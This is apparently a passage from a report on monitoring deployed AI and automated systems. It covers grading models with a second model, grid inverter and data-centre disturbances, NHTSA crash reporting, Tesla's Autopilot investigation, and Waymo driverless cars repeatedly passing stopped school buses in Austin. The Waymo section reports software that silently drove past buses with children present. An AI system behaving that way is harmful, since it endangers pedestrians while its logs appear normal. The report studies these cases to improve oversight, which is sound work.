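The same formula shows why a fault like the first one can escape notice. Anthropic didn't publish the accuracy of misrouted answers, but if it was 75% instead of 95%, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower average accuracy by only 0.16 percentage points. Detecting that drop would take almost 300,000 graded answers in each period. Misrouting 16% of requests would lower accuracy by 3.2 points, and about 940 graded answers in each period would be enough to detect it, but the share was that high for only an hour.

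### A second model as grader

Because human grading is slow, many teams use a second language model to grade the first. If this grader accepts a share *a* of correct answers and rejects a share *b* of wrong ones, the measured accuracy is

measured accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)

where *p* is the true accuracy. With *a* = 0.97 and *b* = 0.80, a true accuracy of 95% appears as 93.2%, and 92% appears as 90.8%. The measured fall is only 2.3 points instead of 3, so the operator needs about 2,160 answers per period instead of 1,056. That may still cost far less than human grading.

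To solve the equation for *p*, the operator first needs people to grade some of the same answers so that it can estimate *a* and *b*. It has to repeat this regularly because the grader can change too. If an update to the grader lowered *a* from 0.97 to 0.94, the corrected accuracy would appear to fall from 95% to 91%, although the model under test hadn't changed.

More seriously, both models may make the same mistakes. If neither has the information that a procedure has been withdrawn, the grader will approve answers based on that procedure. If both models run on the same vendor's servers, a single fault may degrade both the answers and the grading. Using another vendor's model as the grader reduces this risk, and giving the grader the correct source document helps with outdated information.

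### What staff corrections leave out

Operators can also record the corrections that staff make to the model's output. A sudden rise in corrections is a useful warning, and the corrections show which tasks go wrong. But a low number is weak evidence of accuracy, because staff may not notice an error, may ignore it, or may fix it in their own document without recording the change. Pop-up surveys don't solve this. A participant told Rao and colleagues that people may ignore them or respond only when they are unhappy.

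Staff may also check less carefully as they come to trust the tool. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, points to evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear power that experts verify less when they use automation, even if it is highly accurate, and become less likely to detect its errors. The share of answers that staff correct is

correction rate = error rate × share of errors noticed

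If 5% of answers are wrong and staff notice 60% of the errors, they correct 3% of answers. If the error rate then rises to 8% while the share they notice falls to 37.5%, they still correct 3%. The correction rate in the log is unchanged, but the share of answers that are wrong and uncorrected has risen from 2% to 5%.

An operator can estimate the share of errors that reviewers notice by planting some in answers to old requests, which cannot affect the live grid. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, they notice about 60%, so 30 corrections in 1,000 real answers would suggest about 50 errors. With only 20 planted errors, the true number could plausibly be from about 40 to 80. It could be higher if reviewers are more careful in an exercise than in their daily work.

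## Solar inverters and data-centre loads: recording behaviour before it is understood

Grid planners use engineering simulations, not AI, to predict how power stations and large customers will react to a fault on a power line. Since 2016, solar plants and later data centres have repeatedly reacted in ways planners did not expect. Engineers could explain the first large solar failure because recorders at substations had saved the electrical signals before anyone knew they would matter. Some researchers want operators to collect data on AI systems early for the same reason.

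### The Blue Cut fire

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. In North America this current completes 60 cycles a second (60 hertz), so each cycle lasts about 17 milliseconds. The inverter keeps measuring the grid's voltage and frequency, and stops supplying power if either leaves its permitted range.

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire reached a corridor of high-voltage lines in Southern California and caused 15 short circuits by the end of the day. Protective equipment cleared all of them normally, but solar plants cut their output after four of them. The largest loss, 1,178 MW of solar power, followed a 42-millisecond short circuit at 11:45 a.m., according to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017). The plants' inverters had stopped by themselves, since the short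 circuit had not cut off any of the plants.

| Approximate loss | What the inverters did | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 700 MW | Shut down for about five minutes or longer | They measured a frequency below 57 Hz, although the grid's never fell below 59.867 Hz |
| 450 MW | Paused, then took about two minutes to return to full output | The voltage fell below 90% of normal |
| 100 MW | Shut down after starting to pause | Too much current on the solar-panel side, for reasons still unknown in 2017 |

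The largest loss came from a measurement error. A short circuit can suddenly shift the voltage wave, and a device that measures frequency over a very short time may register the shift as a drop in frequency. For example, if a shift delays the end of one cycle by a millisecond, the cycle lasts 17.7 milliseconds instead of 16.7, and a device that times only this cycle will calculate a frequency of 56.6 Hz instead of 60.

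The affected inverters shut down within 10 milliseconds of measuring 57 Hz or less. Many manufacturers believed that a NERC standard required this. NERC's investigators recommended a review to make clear that the standard only permitted it.

### What the fast recordings showed

The utility Southern California Edison read the plants' output about once every four seconds, which showed the loss but not its cause. Digital fault recorders at the substations had captured the voltage wave. Manufacturers played these recordings into their inverters, and one inverter model calculated a frequency close to its 57 Hz limit. Its manufacturer then agreed to a five-second delay before the inverters shut down for low frequency.

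With one reading every *T* seconds, the chance that a reading catches an event lasting *d* seconds is *d*/*T*, if *d* is shorter than *T*. For the 42-millisecond fault and readings four seconds apart, that is about 1%. If a plant paused for one second and then recovered at once, the readings would miss the pause three times out of four. NERC therefore warned that the true losses might be larger than its figures, and that slow readings could have missed some events entirely.

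Once they knew about the problem, Edison and the grid operator CAISO counted eleven such events up to May 2017, three of them smaller than 65 MW. The list starts on the day of the fire, so it doesn't show how long inverters had been doing this.

The investigators then simulated what a single fault could do on a day with a lot of solar power. In the worst case, the voltage would fall low enough to make about 7,200 MW of solar plants pause. If they all shut down instead, the frequency would drop to about 59.37 Hz and trigger automatic power cuts. But the simulation could not represent the measurement error that caused the largest loss in the fire, and the engineers assumed that new settings would fix it. They also modelled the plants' return to full output as a straight line, while a recording from one plant showed a curve.

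### The same failure in Texas

On 9 May 2021, a fault at a gas-fired power station near Odessa, Texas, shut down a 192 MW unit. ERCOT (2022) reported that solar and other inverter-based plants then cut their output by another 1,148 MW, for a total loss of about 1,340 MW. Some were up to 200 miles away, according to TRC Companies' *NERC Issues Odessa Texas Disturbance Report*. The largest single cause, accounting for 389 MW, was inverters losing track of the grid's voltage wave. This was a different fault from the false frequency readings in California, though it occurred in the same part of the inverter.

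The regional reliability body Texas RE noticed the event through a low-frequency alarm, and NERC detected it through a separate network of frequency sensors. Neither could tell from the frequency why the plants had reacted. ERCOT had to ask the plants' owners for information, and NERC's *Odessa Disturbance Webinar* (2021) notes that it took follow-up questions to clarify the causes.

A nearly identical event followed at the same location on 4 June 2022. The grid lost 2,555 MW, 1,711 MW from solar plants and 844 MW from conventional power stations, according to NERC's *2022 Odessa Disturbance Webinar*. The total was close to the largest loss the Texas grid is supposed to withstand. NERC's *Odessa Disturbance Illustrates Need for Immediate Industry Action on Inverter-Based Resources* (2022) said that many of the causes were systemic and that planning studies should capture them.

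The problem continued in the western states. *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*, a report by WECC, the region's reliability body, covers four events in 2024, the first of which reduced generation by 1,046 MW. By then NERC had known about the danger for seven years. The recordings had revealed the cause of the Blue Cut losses within ten months, but nobody had made all plant owners fix their equipment. Replacement can also be expensive. One manufacturer said in 2017 that 40% of its installed inverters would need major changes, or possibly replacement, to keep supplying current when the voltage drops.

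In October 2023, the US energy regulator FERC issued Order 901, which required NERC to write standards for inverter-based plants covering data sharing, checks of simulation models, planning and operating studies, and how plants behave during a fault. One result was PRC-028, which requires plant owners to record disturbances, using logs of events such as inverter fault codes, fast waveform recordings after a trigger, and slower continuous recordings. FERC approved a further group of standards, on models and data, in February 2026, and the last group was still being balloted that August, according to Texas RE.

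### Data centres that leave the grid together

Data centres have batteries and generators to protect their computers from power cuts. When the grid's voltage dips, they may switch to this backup supply within moments. If many do so at once, the grid suddenly has too much power.

On 22 July 2026, data centres using nearly 3.9 GW switched to their own generators after a routine disturbance in grid operator PJM's region. It was the largest such transfer in PJM's history (PJM, 2026) and affected frequency across the whole eastern grid. PJM serves around 10 GW of large computing sites, so roughly two-fifths of that demand may have left the grid at once.

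NERC had been studying similar events since 2022. NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) reports that planning studies had not predicted them. According to MRO's *Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations*, one gap NERC identified was limited recording of how large loads behave during disturbances.

On 4 May 2026, eleven weeks before the PJM event, NERC issued an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven "essential actions". The sixth is to install recorders at data centres and other computing sites, or to get access to recorders already there. The recorders should run continuously at low resolution and switch to high resolution when something triggers them. Grid companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but NERC cannot fine them for ignoring the advice.

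The alert sets no sampling rate, because NERC expects the rate, the triggers and the storage period to differ between sites. The table shows why the choice of rate matters. It assumes a recorder measures voltage and current on each of the grid's three phases and stores each value in two bytes. The first row is a single reading of power.

| Recording | Data from one site | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
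| One reading every 4 seconds | 43 kB a day | A lasting loss of power |
| One set of values per cycle | 62 MB a day | Short pauses and swings |
| 64 samples per cycle, continuous | 4 GB a day | The shape of the wave at any time |
| 64 samples per cycle, 20 seconds per trigger | 0.9 MB per trigger | The shape of the wave around a disturbance |

The recorders also need synchronised clocks. If one timestamps events 50 milliseconds late, a data centre may seem to have reacted after a fault had ended.

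NERC also wants grid companies to test new computing sites before relying on them. Where possible, they should run the site at full load and at no load, and raise and lower its voltage by 10% while measuring the current. The results provide a baseline if the site later behaves strangely. This baseline can become outdated, so NERC wants planners to require new studies when a site changes use, for instance from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.

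In August, NERC (2026) published drafts of binding standards, one of which covers disturbance monitoring at computing sites. Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the package passed its final ballot in October and would apply to sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kV or above. Twenty neighbouring sites of 49 MW would therefore be exempt, although together they could drop 980 MW of load. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November. PJM's proposal would require large sites to stay connected through brief disturbances.

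Another draft would require sites to document that the settings in their simulation models match the installed equipment (ERCOT, 2026). This is useful but would not have revealed the main problem in the Blue Cut fire. A model with the correct 57 Hz limit would still have predicted no shutdown, because the grid's actual frequency stayed far above that limit. To find such an error, engineers have to compare the model with a recording of what the equipment did.

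### The argument for recording early

The first reason to record early is that missed measurements can't be taken later. If the Californian substations had stored only one reading every four seconds, no later analysis could have recovered the distorted wave. Similarly, a utility that overwrites yesterday's temperature inputs can't find out next year whether its demand model received wrong ones. Downloading the weather data again won't show what the model received.

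A second reason is that a baseline has to come from before the fault. If a grid operator begins saving a language model's answers only after staff complain, it can measure how accurate the model is now, but not whether it has got worse. The earlier test for a fall in accuracy needs graded answers from before and after the suspected fall. Grading can wait, so the operator can save answers from the start at little cost and pay people to grade the old ones only if it suspects a problem. Participants in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' NIST report also worried about missing baselines.

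Engineers also struggle to predict which variable will matter. In the Blue Cut fire, the crucial one was the frequency that the inverters calculated, but an engineer choosing what to monitor at a solar plant beforehand would probably have picked power, voltage and the grid's actual frequency. Engineers could reconstruct the calculated frequency later because they had the raw voltage wave and could feed it to the same kind of inverter. They could not have done this with one-second averages of the voltage.

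For an AI system, the equivalent is to save the raw inputs and keep a working copy of each model version. Staff can then rerun an old case and examine quantities that nobody logged at the time. An intermittent fault, such as the third Claude fault, may not recur in the rerun, so operators should also record whatever they can about the original conditions.

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) make a similar case on a larger scale in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. They want governments to combine information on how companies build models into products, how people use them and what incidents follow. Without records of use, a government that learns of 50 incidents cannot tell whether they came from a thousand uses or a billion, or which kinds of use are dangerous.

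The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless, while those that wait for strong evidence may be unprepared for a serious harm. Recording is one of the easier precautions to defend here because it produces the missing evidence, and an operator can delete worthless data later but can't recover data it never collected.

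### Is it worth the cost?

A simple calculation shows when a recorder pays for itself:

*c* < *p* × *q* × *V*

Here *c* is the yearly cost of recording, *p* the yearly chance of an event that needs explaining, *q* the chance that the recording explains it when nothing else would, and *V* the value of the explanation. Suppose a recorder costs $100,000 to buy, install and maintain over ten years, or $10,000 a year. If *p* is 5% and *q* is 50%, recording is worthwhile if an explanation is worth more than $400,000. An explanation seems likely to be worth that much for a fault that can remove 1,000 MW, but unlikely to be for a fault in a small pump.

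This calculation is weak because operators must guess *p* and *q*, which is hardest for faults that nobody has seen yet. Anyone can justify a recorder by assuming a large enough disaster. It makes more sense to start with sites where a failure would be serious or where the equipment is widely used elsewhere, since explaining a fault at one site then helps the others. NERC allows this by letting grid companies decide with their regional coordinator which sites need recorders.

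Storage usually costs less than installation and staff time. A site that saves 20 seconds of fast recording for each of 100 triggers a year needs about 92 MB, while continuous recording at the same rate would take about 1.5 TB. NERC did not know how much work its advice would cause, and in the draft alert it asked companies to rate the effort for each action as "low", "significant" or "cumbersome".

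### Privacy and security

A recording of a substation's voltage contains little about any person, but household meter readings can show when people are at home, and the inputs to a hospital's model include diagnoses. Staff also type confidential details into language models. Operators can reduce the privacy risk by replacing names with codes, limiting access and deleting records after a fixed period.

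Each of these measures can also remove evidence. If a hospital deletes patients' ages, nobody can later discover that its model fails for the elderly. Limits on access hampered Anthropic's investigation in 2025. One compromise is to let software run tests on the full records and show staff only the totals, and to require separate approval for opening individual cases.

Pooling data from many operators creates a security risk. Under NERC's alert, planners collect the voltage limits at which data centres disconnect and the settings of their backup systems. Someone who stole this information for a whole region could work out which line to attack to make the most data centres disconnect at once. NERC promises to protect confidential information in the reports it compiles from companies' replies, but the planners' own databases need protection too.

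It is safer to keep detailed recordings at each site and send them only when an investigator asks, but this can delay the investigation. After the first Odessa event, ERCOT had to question plant owners more than once. If a site overwrites its recordings after ten days, an investigator who asks for them on day fourteen will be too late. A site can avoid this by locking the relevant recordings as soon as it learns of a disturbance nearby, even if its own equipment seemed to work normally.

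### Data that nobody analyses

Many organisations already have more data than they look at, such as FirstEnergy's paper charts in 2003 and the neglected configuration log in Leest and colleagues' focus groups, so critics can reasonably ask what another archive would add.

Recordings that nobody reads can still be used to explain a failure afterwards, as they were in California, but they don't shorten the detection delay, and they may lead managers to think somebody is monitoring the system. A grid company can detect problems sooner by automatically comparing the recordings with its simulation. After each trigger, software feeds the recorded voltage into the model of the site to predict how much power the site should have used. If the prediction is 200 MW and the site used 20 MW, the software alerts an analyst. This makes small events useful, because a harmless loss of 30 MW can reveal the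 same wrong assumption as a loss of 1,178 MW.

The company also needs someone with the authority to act on what the analyst finds. The two Odessa events are the best evidence for this, because NERC had already investigated the first when a nearly identical one happened at the same place.

### What a trigger loses

A triggered recorder holds the most recent data, perhaps the last ten seconds, and continually overwrites it. If the voltage drops below a limit, the recorder saves that data and keeps recording for a little longer. It discards nearly everything, which resolves most objections about cost and privacy. It works well for short circuits because they disturb the voltage sharply, however the inverters respond.

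A silent error does not trigger the recorder. If rooftop solar panels slowly make a demand forecast 100 MW too high at noon, no input crosses a limit, and the recorder overwrites the evidence every ten seconds. Similarly, a dangerous manoeuvre by an automated car may never trigger a compulsory crash report if it ends without a crash.

An operator will have data from the start of an error only if it keeps data for longer than the error takes to detect. A one-week archive would have lost the start of the Claude faults, and even six months might have been too short for some of the errors in ERCOT's price data. Since nobody knows how long an undiscovered error will take to detect, the operator has to choose a generous period. A year has the advantage of covering every season.

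Many AI systems in infrastructure produce so little data that operators can record all of it, without needing a trigger to start recording. An hourly demand model with 200 inputs, each stored in eight bytes, takes in about 14 MB a year, which an operator can keep for decades. For fast electrical signals, camera images or long conversations, the operator can combine a continuous summary with detailed recordings, some started by a trigger and others made at random times.

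The random recordings are meant to capture errors that do not trigger a recording. Suppose a recorder saves one random minute of every hour at full resolution, which takes about 66 MB a day. If each minute independently has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the chance of capturing at least one faulty minute is 1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 21% in a day and more than 99% in a month. Someone still has to recognise the fault in the recording. The method is also poor at catching rare events, because a single error lasting a few seconds has about a one-in-sixty chance of appearing in the sample.

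## Automated driving: crash reports and school-bus violations

Since 2021, companies that make or run automated cars in the United States have had to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). This requirement works like the triggered recorders described earlier, with a crash as the trigger. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children in Austin, Texas. The taxis hit nobody, so no crash report revealed the problem. Most of the public evidence came from cameras on the school district's buses.

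### Which crashes companies must report

The reporting duty comes from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version of the order. It covers Level 2 driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while the driver keeps watching the road. It also covers automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5), which do all of the driving in at least some conditions. Waymo's cars are Level 4 and carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. The order applies to a list of carmakers, suppliers and fleet operators, so a private Tesla owner doesn't have to report anything.

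| | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Report within five days | Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person | The same, or a vehicle needs towing |
| Report by the 15th of the next month | Nothing | Other crashes with damage above $1,000, and smaller ones if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

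A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't leave out a crash on the grounds that the system switched off just before impact. The five-day deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the claim. Late or false reports can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day.

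When NHTSA issued the first version in June 2021, the United States had no federal standard for how well an automated system must drive. But companies already had to recall vehicles with dangerous defects, and NHTSA could demand information to check that they did. It argued that it needed timely reports because the technology was changing quickly and companies were testing it on public roads. Until then, NHTSA had received few early notices of crashes, and these were inconsistent between companies, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). In a 2026 filing, NHTSA also justified the reports by saying that these systems "fundamentally alter the task of driving". A standard written in 2021 would have relied on guesses about how automated cars fail, and there is a similar case for recording grid disturbances early.

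NHTSA has since made two substantive changes to the order. The 2023 amendment mainly formalized changes the industry had requested and practices NHTSA already required. The 2025 amendment reduced the reporting workload. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, while previously they had to report the most serious ones within one day. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle was towed, or a crash in which another car lightly bumped a driverless one. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) quotes Peter Simshauser, NHTSA's chief counsel, as saying that companies would "spend less time on unnecessary process while still advancing safety". The order now runs until April 2028. NHTSA had also planned to propose a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated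 Driving*.

### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA soon used the reports in its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which it had opened after Teslas struck vehicles at emergency scenes. By June 2022, it had reviewed 191 crashes. In nine of eleven vehicles with suitable data, Autopilot gave no alert about the driver's attention until the last minute before the crash, and in four of those nine it gave none at all. Most of these drivers had satisfied the system's check that their hands were on the wheel. The check was therefore working as Tesla had designed it but was a poor measure of whether drivers were watching the road.

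NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed the case in April 2024 (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). Investigators studied video and data from the cars in detail for 446 crashes from 2018 to August 2022. The other 510 came from one year of reports under the Standing General Order. For these, investigators relied mainly on Tesla's written descriptions and had video and logs for only some crashes, but they reached similar conclusions.

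In 211 of the 956 crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. These crashes killed 14 people. In 109 of them, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of those it had been visible for at least five seconds. They concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla had recalled the software in December 2023, after stating in a filing that Autopilot's controls may be insufficient in certain circumstances. NHTSA closed the investigation but opened a new one into whether the recall had worked.

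The investigators ruled out just over a quarter of the 956 crashes as Autopilot failures. They set aside 165 because another vehicle was at fault and 81 because Autopilot was not fully on or had nothing to do with the crash. They couldn't reach a conclusion about another 131.

The count also left crashes out. Tesla receives crash data from a car only if there is a mobile signal and the crash has not damaged the antenna. Even then, the data mostly comes from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. According to NHTSA, airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla had not learned of through this system, and said that Tesla misses even some severe crashes.

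The 2025 amendment may widen this gap. In 145 of the 956 crashes, the car lost traction on a wet or otherwise slippery road, and such cars often hit a barrier. Tesla would not have to report such a crash now if the car needed towing but no airbag deployed and nobody went to hospital.

### Counts without miles

Most of Tesla's competitors told NHTSA that they learn of crashes mainly when customers file claims. This makes report counts a poor way to compare companies. Suppose two companies' cars each have 100 crashes in 100 million miles. One company learns of 60 through automatic messages from its cars, while the other learns of 10 through customers' calls. The first will seem six times as dangerous, and it could improve its apparent record by switching off the messages. When NHTSA compared Tesla with other carmakers, it therefore considered not only report counts but also how the crashes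 had happened and how each system kept drivers attentive.

The order doesn't require companies to report how far their systems drive, so a rise in crashes could mean that the cars have become worse or that there are more of them. Driver-assistance and driverless systems are also hard to compare, because companies have to report minor damage only for the driverless ones. NHTSA warns on its data page that several companies may report the same crash, so the number of reports may exceed the number of crashes.

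Tesla's Summon feature, which moves a car without anyone inside, shows how much it can help to know how often a system is used. Electrek (2026) reports that NHTSA found 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, and compared them with millions of Summon sessions. Even if there had been only one million sessions, the rate would be one incident in about 6,300 sessions. Nearly all the crashes caused minor damage and none involved an injury, and NHTSA closed the case.

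### What a clean record proves

A company may have no errors to report at all. How reassuring this is depends on how long the system has been running. Suppose that errors occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is

P(no errors) = e^(−λ*T*)

To find the highest rate that is still plausible, an analyst sets this chance to 5%. Then λ*T* = ln 20 ≈ 3, which gives

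λ ≈ 3/*T*

By the statistical rule of three, if a system runs for 3,000 independent hours without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about one per 1,000 hours. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of such trials would include at least one error. An error-free run of this length therefore doesn't show that the true rate is zero, or even close to it.

The rule gives too low a bound on the error rate if the hours are similar to one another or if errors can go unnoticed. When 300 cars each drive for ten hours in the same dry week, they log 3,000 hours but provide almost no evidence about rain. If a monitor detects only half of the errors, the bound doubles to one error per 500 hours.

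For rare harms, the required distance is very large. Roughly 1.2 people die on US roads per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its automated fleet does no worse. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At that rate, 250 million miles would take nearly two and a half years.

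Miles and hours can also be the wrong units. A car can drive for weeks without meeting a school bus that has its stop sign out, so millions of miles may include very few chances to pass one illegally. The number of stopped buses the cars have met is the relevant figure. Cars that obeyed the law at all 300 buses they met might still have a violation rate of one in 100.

### School buses in Austin

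In Texas, drivers in both directions generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends a sign, called the stop arm, to let children on or off. Austin's school district has cameras on its buses to catch drivers who don't. Software picks out suspected violations, staff at the contractor BusPatrol filter the clips, and district police check them and mail a citation to the car's owner, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

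Police for the Austin school district (Austin ISD) had heard nothing about Waymo from bus drivers. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that they reviewed the footage after news that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. In a letter to Waymo on 20 November, Austin ISD (2025) listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. In one, the car passed while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

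| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 August 2025 | School starts in Austin, and the district's count of violations begins |
| Mid-September | Most of Waymo's fleet receives software first released on 20 August |
| 22 September | A Waymo car drives around a stopped school bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a fix in all affected cars |
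| 1 December | The Austin cameras record a further violation |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall for the software in 3,067 cars |
| 23 January 2026 | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opens an investigation |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix worked |

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. The August software changed how they predict what other vehicles will do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and drive on to make room. The car's other sensors and collision avoidance kept working and nothing signalled a fault, so this was a silent error by the definition used earlier.

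The August software can't have caused every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all for incidents between 25 September and 14 November, so at least seven of the district's 19 violations have another cause or no established cause. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 onwards, and the faulty version did not yet exist in May. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that in the Atlanta case that made the news, its car was leaving a driveway blocked by the bus and couldn't see the bus's lights or stop sign.

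### Violations after the first fix

On 5 November, Waymo told the district in a letter that it had updated its software to fix the problem. Five of the 19 violations came after this letter, the last on 14 November. The district took these five as proof that the updates were not working, but Waymo was installing them gradually until 17 November, so some or all of the cars involved may still have had the old software.

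That excuse doesn't apply to the violation on 1 December. The recall nine days later didn't change the cars, because Waymo had already replaced the software it covered. School Transportation News reports that Waymo and the district also held a four-hour test with seven buses and two Waymo cars, and that two or three more violations followed. By 23 January the district had counted 23 violations.

One of the later violations had a different cause, and a perfect correction of the August software would not have prevented it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the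 assistant answered "No". The car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

### The federal inquiries and Waymo's reply

The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot enforce them. Its investigation was still open in September 2026. The safety researcher Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, had expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

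NHTSA closed its first investigation in November 2026 and replaced it with the inquiry into the fix. That inquiry was still open in early December. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished installing the fix. This implies that NHTSA knows of many more violations than the Austin footage shows. If its total includes the 19 earlier violations counted by the district, at least 20 must have happened later, but the district had counted only four more by late January.

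Without the number of stopped buses the cars met before and after the fix, the share of incidents after the fix can't show whether it reduced the violation rate. The period before the fix was about three months of the school year, and the period after it was nearly a year. Waymo's fleet may also have driven more in the second period.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo's reply is consistent with NHTSA's statement if most of the later incidents happened before April or didn't lead to citations.

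Waymo had refused the district's request to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. It said the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, stressed that none of the incidents had involved a collision (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). Waymo also claims twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers (Campus Safety, *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*, 2026).

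If the claim about pedestrians is right, it is a strong argument for keeping the cars on the road in general. But it is an average over all driving, so it could be true even if the cars were worse than people during their few encounters with school buses. According to Waymo's recall filing, its safety board considered how often human drivers pass buses illegally, but the filing gives no rates for human drivers or for Waymo's cars.

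Human drivers in Austin often pass stopped school buses illegally. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district now records a little over 7,000 violations a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before it worked with BusPatrol. Over a school year of 36 weeks, that is about 190 a week, so Waymo's 1.5 a week made up about 0.8% of the total. Whether its cars broke the law more often than other vehicles depends on their share of the traffic that met stopped buses, which nobody has published. If that share was 0.4%, they did so twice as often as other vehicles, but if it was 1.6%, they did so half as often.

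The district attributes part of the fall in violations to fewer repeat offenders. A citation can change the habits of the person who receives it, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so all of them can repeat a mistake until engineers fix the software. One good fix can correct thousands of cars within days.

### Why crash reports missed the error

NHTSA's opening file for its first investigation lists one report, from the media, and none from the manufacturer. Waymo had not broken the Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes, because passing a school bus without hitting anything is not a crash. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and sent the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026).

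A crash-based reporting rule can take many years to reveal an error of this kind. If one illegal pass in 1,000 ended in a collision, then at 1.5 passes a week, the first collision in Austin would come after about 18 school years on average. The report would arrive within five days of the collision, but a car would already have hit somebody, and hundreds of earlier illegal passes would have gone unused as warnings.

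Waymo detected part of the problem itself. On 22 September, its monitoring picked up a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. In October, its engineers noticed that such events had become more frequent and found the cause. Waymo thus diagnosed the problem within a few weeks of the software's wide release, faster than in many cases in earlier sections. However, parents, schools and NHTSA could not see these internal figures, and the district's count had started in August.

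An outside camera's record doesn't depend on the car's software. If the software wrongly concludes that the car should make way for a bus, the car's log will show correct behaviour. On 12 January the log would even have included a person's confirmation that no bus was signalling. A company that searches its logs for cars that ignored an active stop arm will miss cases in which both the software and the human assistant failed to identify one. The state of the stop arm is known on the bus, so the bus's record can serve as ground truth, just as a second meter can expose an error in the first.

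NHTSA could require reports of illegal passes as well as crashes. It took a step in this direction in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each car had encountered and how the company had learned of each incident. It also requested video of incidents that were not reportable under the order. A permanent duty would be harder to run because companies would have to recognise their own violations, and the one that searched most carefully would report the most. The same problem makes Tesla's crash counts hard to compare. Independent records from buses, traffic cameras or police would reduce this bias, but only where they exist.

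### Testing whether a fix worked

A company can first test a fix by feeding recorded sensor data from past violations into the new software and checking that it would keep the car stopped. This is quick and endangers nobody, but it covers only failures that someone has already found. The recordings also can't show how other drivers would have reacted if the car had behaved differently.

Tests with real buses add some realism, but short ones can easily miss rare errors. If the two cars in Austin had encountered a stopped bus 100 times in the four hours without a mistake, their true error rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three. If the true rate were one in 200, a test of this length would find no errors about three times in five. A staged test may also leave out important conditions, such as impatient drivers overtaking the bus or a remote assistant misreading the picture.

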